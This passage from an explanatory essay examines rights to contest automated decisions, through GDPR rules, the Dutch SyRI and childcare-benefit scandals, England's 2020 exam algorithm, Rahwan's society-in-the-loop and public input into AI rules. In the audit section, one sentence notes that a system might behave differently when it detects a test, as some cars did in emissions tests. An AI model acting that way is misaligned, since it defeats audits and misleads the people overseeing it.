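Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, people can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest an automated decision based on a contract or consent. Under the SCHUFA judgment, a statute that authorises automated decisions must provide the same rights. The UK safeguards are similar.

The GDPR normally allows an organisation a month to respond to such a request, and up to three months if the case is complex. It does not expressly require the agency to keep paying in the meantime. But the cleaner could dispute the accuracy of the wage report under Article 18 and ask the agency to restrict its use of the figure while it checks. Article 18 has exceptions, including one for important public interests, so this might not stop the suspension. The cleaner should also ask the agency to correct the figure, or next month's run may flag the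 claim again.

Lawmakers have left the quality of the second look largely open. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* notes that there is no guidance on how to judge a human review that takes place after an automated decision. A different employee is a start, but a colleague at the next desk with the same savings target, file and risk score will probably reach the same conclusion. The second reviewer is independent to the extent that they:

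- took no part in the suspension and do not report to the manager responsible for it;
- read the cleaner's evidence before they see the score and the first reviewer's reasons;
- can obtain new evidence and restore the payment themselves;
- face no more questions for reversing a decision than for upholding it.

A plan for unemployment benefit appeals in Nevada fails at least the second and fourth of these tests. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes how an AI tool would read the hearing transcript and evidence, then recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee would sign the ruling if they agreed with it or revise it if they didn't, and the department would investigate any discrepancy. The tool was meant to cut the work on a ruling from three hours to five minutes. At that pace, someone who appeals against an automated decision could easily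 receive a second decision that is also automated in practice, even though a referee has signed it.

If the second reviewer refuses to help, the cleaner can complain to the data protection authority or go to a tribunal or court. Unlike a reviewer, a court can decide whether the law allows the system at all. Because an appeal can take eight months, the cleaner should first ask the court for an interim order to continue the payments.

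### Are people owed a human decision?

These rights rest on the idea that a person, not a machine, should decide important matters about people's lives. France adopted a version of this idea in 1978, when it prohibited courts and public bodies from basing assessments of someone's conduct solely on an automated profile. The case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, shows why human judgment matters. She was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the mistake emerged only when one conscientious person looked into the result.

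In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) retells that story but still rejects a general right to a human decision. Huq argues that machine learning will often make fewer errors than people at tasks both can do. Huq cites a study estimating that a model could cut the rate of repeat offending among released domestic violence defendants from 20 to 10 per cent.

Huq also doubts that a human decision is more respectful than an automated one. A claimant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger rank them in a few minutes, and the stranger may dislike them. An official's reasoning can be as hard to understand as a model's. Huq accepts that people may trust machines too much and that automation can increase the state's power, but thinks frequent audits and structural reforms would deal with these problems better than scattered individuals asserting a right to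 a human decision.

Huq would not use machines where there is no good measure of what they should predict, or where the decision involves a moral judgement. Elsewhere, Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. The system making the decision would not rely on flawed training data, would meet common industry standards, and would respect due process, privacy and equality.

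This would have greatly helped the people harmed by badly built systems, but it would do less for people whom a good system wrongly flags. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, so that 95 of every 100 claims it scores at 0.95 are irregular. The households behind the other five claims have still done nothing wrong. Better calibration cannot help them because the model's data lacks the evidence that would clear them, so they need a way to supply it.

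Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, accordingly argue for an individual right to contest decisions as well as rules for whole systems. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object more broadly to the argument that machines must be an improvement because people decide so badly. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Adam-Prassl (2026), whose position in *The Right to a Human Decision* is closer to Huq's, concludes that the right in Article 22 "has failed on all counts", from accuracy to dignity, and that the law needs other ways to foster human agency.

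Huq is right that a human signature is worth little in itself. If a program accepted the cleaner's payslip and restored the payment within a minute, the cleaner would have no reason to prefer a person who took a month. A refusal is different. The claimant whose sister came to nurse a dying parent is asking the agency to make an exception, and that requires the kind of moral judgement Huq would keep from machines. The strongest claim is therefore to a hearing, before the agency finally refuses, with someone who can consider new facts and act on them.

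### How few people appeal

KFF, an American health policy research organisation, reports that in 2023 private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme for older people wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of these refusals, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of the decisions they reconsidered. The figures cover refusals by people as well as by software. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the other refusals may have been wrong less often, but it would be surprising if nearly all of them were right.

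A bad system can look good when few people appeal. In the earlier example, 4,900 of the 6,500 flags were false. If the agency suspends every flagged household and one in ten of the wrongly suspended households appeals, there will be 490 appeals. If 400 of them succeed, the agency can truthfully report that it reversed only 6 per cent of its suspensions, although 75 per cent were wrong.

Some people do not appeal because they are ill, cannot read the letter or expect to lose. Others do not know there is anything to appeal, so they depend on somebody else to discover the problem. A job applicant whom a ranking tool placed 400th may receive the same rejection as one whose application a recruiter read. Someone whom the police watch more closely because of a score receives no letter.

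### SyRI, a system that worked in secret

SyRI was a Dutch system that combined government records to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes 17 categories of data that SyRI could use, from debts and housing to education and health insurance. The court found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify. The authorities had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts.

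A public foundation replaced names with codes and compared the data with a secret risk model. It then sent the matches to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who looked for mistakes and decided whom to report as worth investigating. The authorities did not notify people individually of these reports, so people could find out only by asking.

Campaign groups, two authors and a national council representing benefit claimants sued the state in March 2018, and a trade union federation joined them. On 5 February 2020, the court declared the SyRI law incompatible with the right to private life, six years after it took effect. The judges accepted the aim of fighting fraud and did not find that SyRI had discriminated. But neither they nor the people affected could check how SyRI selected suspects, so they could not tell whether the law guarded against discrimination.

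The analysts' check did not persuade the judges that the system was lawful, partly because nobody outside could see how the analysts made the final selection. The judges also could not establish whether the inspectorate kept its analysts sufficiently separate from its investigators. The inspectorate was represented on the body that advised on each project, and could itself take part in one. Privacy First, one of the claimants, reports that the government did not appeal and that Rotterdam and other cities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019.

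### The parents who did appeal

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, thousands of families knew that something had gone wrong. From 2013, the tax authorities used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of errors. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), not having Dutch nationality raised the score. A high score stopped the payments, and an official then reviewed the file but could not see what had produced the score.

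The officials' review often made things worse. They could label parents as fraudsters over a small mistake and reclaim all the benefit a family had received over a missing signature. If the authorities labelled parents as fraudsters and reclaimed more than 3,000 euros, they automatically assumed intent or gross negligence and refused to let the parents repay in instalments. Parents who asked which document was missing often received no answer. The department also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason not to search thoroughly for innocent explanations.

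Many parents went to court, and some won at first. But the tax authorities appealed, and the highest administrative court upheld the rule that a small discrepancy could cost a family the whole year's benefit, according to the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021). The court did not change its interpretation until October 2019. By then the national ombudsman had criticised the treatment of 232 families, and lawyers, journalists and members of parliament had pursued the matter for years. The tax authorities' chief legal adviser had warned of serious problems in a 2017 memo, but parliament did not receive the full memo until December 2020.

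A parliamentary inquiry reported that the authorities had accused between 25,000 and 35,000 people of intent or gross negligence, and that 94 per cent of these accusations were unjustified. That figure includes cases in which officials had not recorded or explained their reasons, so it does not prove that 94 per cent of the parents were innocent. The government resigned in January 2021.

Redress has taken longer than the harm did. The authorities had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications for redress by the end of 2025, according to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. The Eerste Kamer (2026), its upper house, reports that recognised parents received about 40,400 euros each on average. The government aims to finish the financial compensation by the end of 2027, about 14 years after the model was introduced.

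A better model alone would not have prevented all this. The harsh repayment rule applied regardless of the score, and Amnesty International does not attribute the whole scandal to the algorithm. For the same reason, the cleaner needs a court that will examine the rule for suspending payments as well as the accuracy of the flag.

### Exam grades corrected in four days

England's exam algorithm of 2020 failed much more publicly. The pandemic had closed schools, so teachers proposed a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. For most classes, Ofqual's algorithm used the school's results from the previous three years, adjusted for students' earlier attainment, to set how many of each grade to award. It then gave out the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. If nobody at a school had achieved an A in physics in those years, even an outstanding student could struggle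 to get one. In very small classes, which are more common at private schools, the teachers' proposed grades counted instead.

Teachers took part at the beginning, but nobody checked each student's final grade against that student's work before the results came out. Students could not appeal themselves, and schools could appeal only on narrow grounds. A parliamentary committee had warned in July about unfairness and the appeal process. The Royal Statistical Society had offered Ofqual two experts but objected to the confidentiality agreement Ofqual wanted them to sign.

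Students received their A-level results on 13 August. They protested in the streets against the lowered grades and prepared legal challenges. On 17 August the government dropped the algorithm and gave students their teachers' grades if these were higher.

Students noticed the fault quickly because hundreds of thousands got their results on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers expected. By contrast, the Dutch parents received separate letters over several years, and most people in SyRI received nothing. Four days was still too long for some students whose university places had already gone to others.

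The correction also made grades harder to compare with those of other years, because teachers graded generously and the share of top A-level grades rose from about a quarter to well over a third. Ofqual had put that comparison ahead of individual students' prospects, and a reviewer reading one student's file could not have settled whether that was right.

### What Rahwan adds to the human in the loop

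Rahwan developed society-in-the-loop for choices of this kind. An operator supervising an autopilot shares the goal of landing safely with everyone on board. A system that affects a whole society has no such agreed goal, so people must first settle how to trade one value against another, and who should receive the benefits and bear the burdens. Rahwan describes society-in-the-loop as human-in-the-loop plus a social contract, meaning an agreement about how those who hold power may use that power.

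The benefit agency faces such a trade-off when it sets the score at which the model flags a claim. At the present setting, the model finds 1,600 irregular claims and wrongly flags 4,900 others. Suppose a stricter setting would find 1,200 and wrongly flag 1,800. The stricter setting would miss 400 more irregular claims but spare 3,100 households from being wrongly flagged, nearly eight for each additional claim missed. A reviewer can apply either setting, but has no authority to decide how many innocent households should come under suspicion to find one irregular claim.

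Rahwan suggests finding out what people value through surveys, design methods that consider values from the start and, more doubtfully, automated analysis of opinions on social media. Rahwan proposes reconciling their answers through voting methods and a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. Someone who might turn out to be either a taxpayer or the cleaner would probably accept slightly higher taxes to avoid the risk of losing a home.

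People must then be able to check whether the system complies with the agreement. Rahwan thinks reading the source code is of little help, because discrimination often arises from how an algorithm and its data interact. Auditors should test the system's behaviour, for instance by submitting made-up job applications that differ only in an irrelevant detail. They should also monitor it in real use, perhaps with the help of other programs, because it might behave differently when it detects a test, as some cars did in emissions tests.

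The 2017 proposal leaves open who would organise this and what would happen if the agency ignored the result. Feedback would also be much slower than with an individual review, so it could change next year's threshold but would come too late to help the cleaner pay this month's rent.

### What organisations have tried since

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives workers a role in overseeing the software that manages them. A delivery or taxi platform must consult workers' representatives before it introduces an automated monitoring or decision-making system or changes one substantially. It must also evaluate the system's effects on workers at least every two years and involve the representatives in the evaluation. The representatives may bring in an expert, whom the platform pays if it has more than 250 workers in the country. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive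 into national law, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

The directive also gives workers individual rights. Only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and a worker who asks for a review must get a written reply with reasons within two weeks. Workers' representatives can notice patterns beyond one driver's report of a wrongful suspension, such as 30 drivers losing their accounts after the same software update.

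AI companies have also asked the public about the rules for their models. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. The model showed less social bias than a comparison model on a standard test and was about equally capable. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave and changed some of its rules. In both projects, the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers.

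### When the majority is wrong about a minority

Public input can go wrong if the decision would not harm most participants. Suppose 3 per cent of claimants have several jobs, and the agency asks all claimants whether the model should treat a second employer as suspicious. If only 10 per cent of claimants with several jobs agree but 80 per cent of the others do, the proposal wins with about 78 per cent of the vote.

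The software that Anthropic used partly addresses this problem. It groups participants by how they vote, then multiplies the groups' levels of agreement. If the two kinds of claimants formed separate groups, this proposal would score only 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. A proposal supported by 70 per cent of one group and 75 per cent of the other would score about 0.53, although it has fewer supporters overall. But the software may not identify a small minority as a separate group, and a low score does not prohibit anything.

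Some questions should not be decided by a vote. Rahwan and colleagues' Moral Machine, an online survey about unavoidable accidents with self-driving cars, collected about 40 million decisions. Participants tended to spare the young over the old. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already ruled out choosing by age. Similarly, claimants may help choose the agency's threshold, but they cannot vote to flag foreign-born households more often, because equality law and the Charter apply regardless of public support.

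The public can also be wrong about what works. Huq mentions that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, it returned to human judgement and found far fewer. Rahwan accepts that lay people cannot master every technical question, but argues that experts have no special authority over values. On that view, Flint's residents should have been told the tool's success rate and given a say in how to share out the work fairly.

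### Consultation without power

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model for detecting fraud in welfare applications shows that consultation can achieve little. According to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, the city consulted experts, tested for bias and presented its plan to a council of welfare recipients and their advocates. The council opposed the plan, but the city went ahead with a pilot in 2023. The city abandoned the model only when the pilot showed new biases, including against women and Dutch nationals.

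Consultation can still give the agency information it lacks. Cleaners and casual workers could have warned it about double wage reports before it bought the model. Consultation can also prepare people to use other powers. The claimants' council in the SyRI case existed mainly to advise the authorities, but it went to court when advice was not enough. The platform workers' representatives, who have no general veto, can take what they learn from an evaluation to a regulator or a judge.

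The objection is right about consultation that the organisation is free to ignore. The benefit agency could instead give its claimants' panel the right to see monthly error rates, commission an independent test and pause new suspensions until the director replies publicly. Panel members who had recently lost a month's rent because of a late payroll entry would probably ask about the wage feed before they asked about the model.
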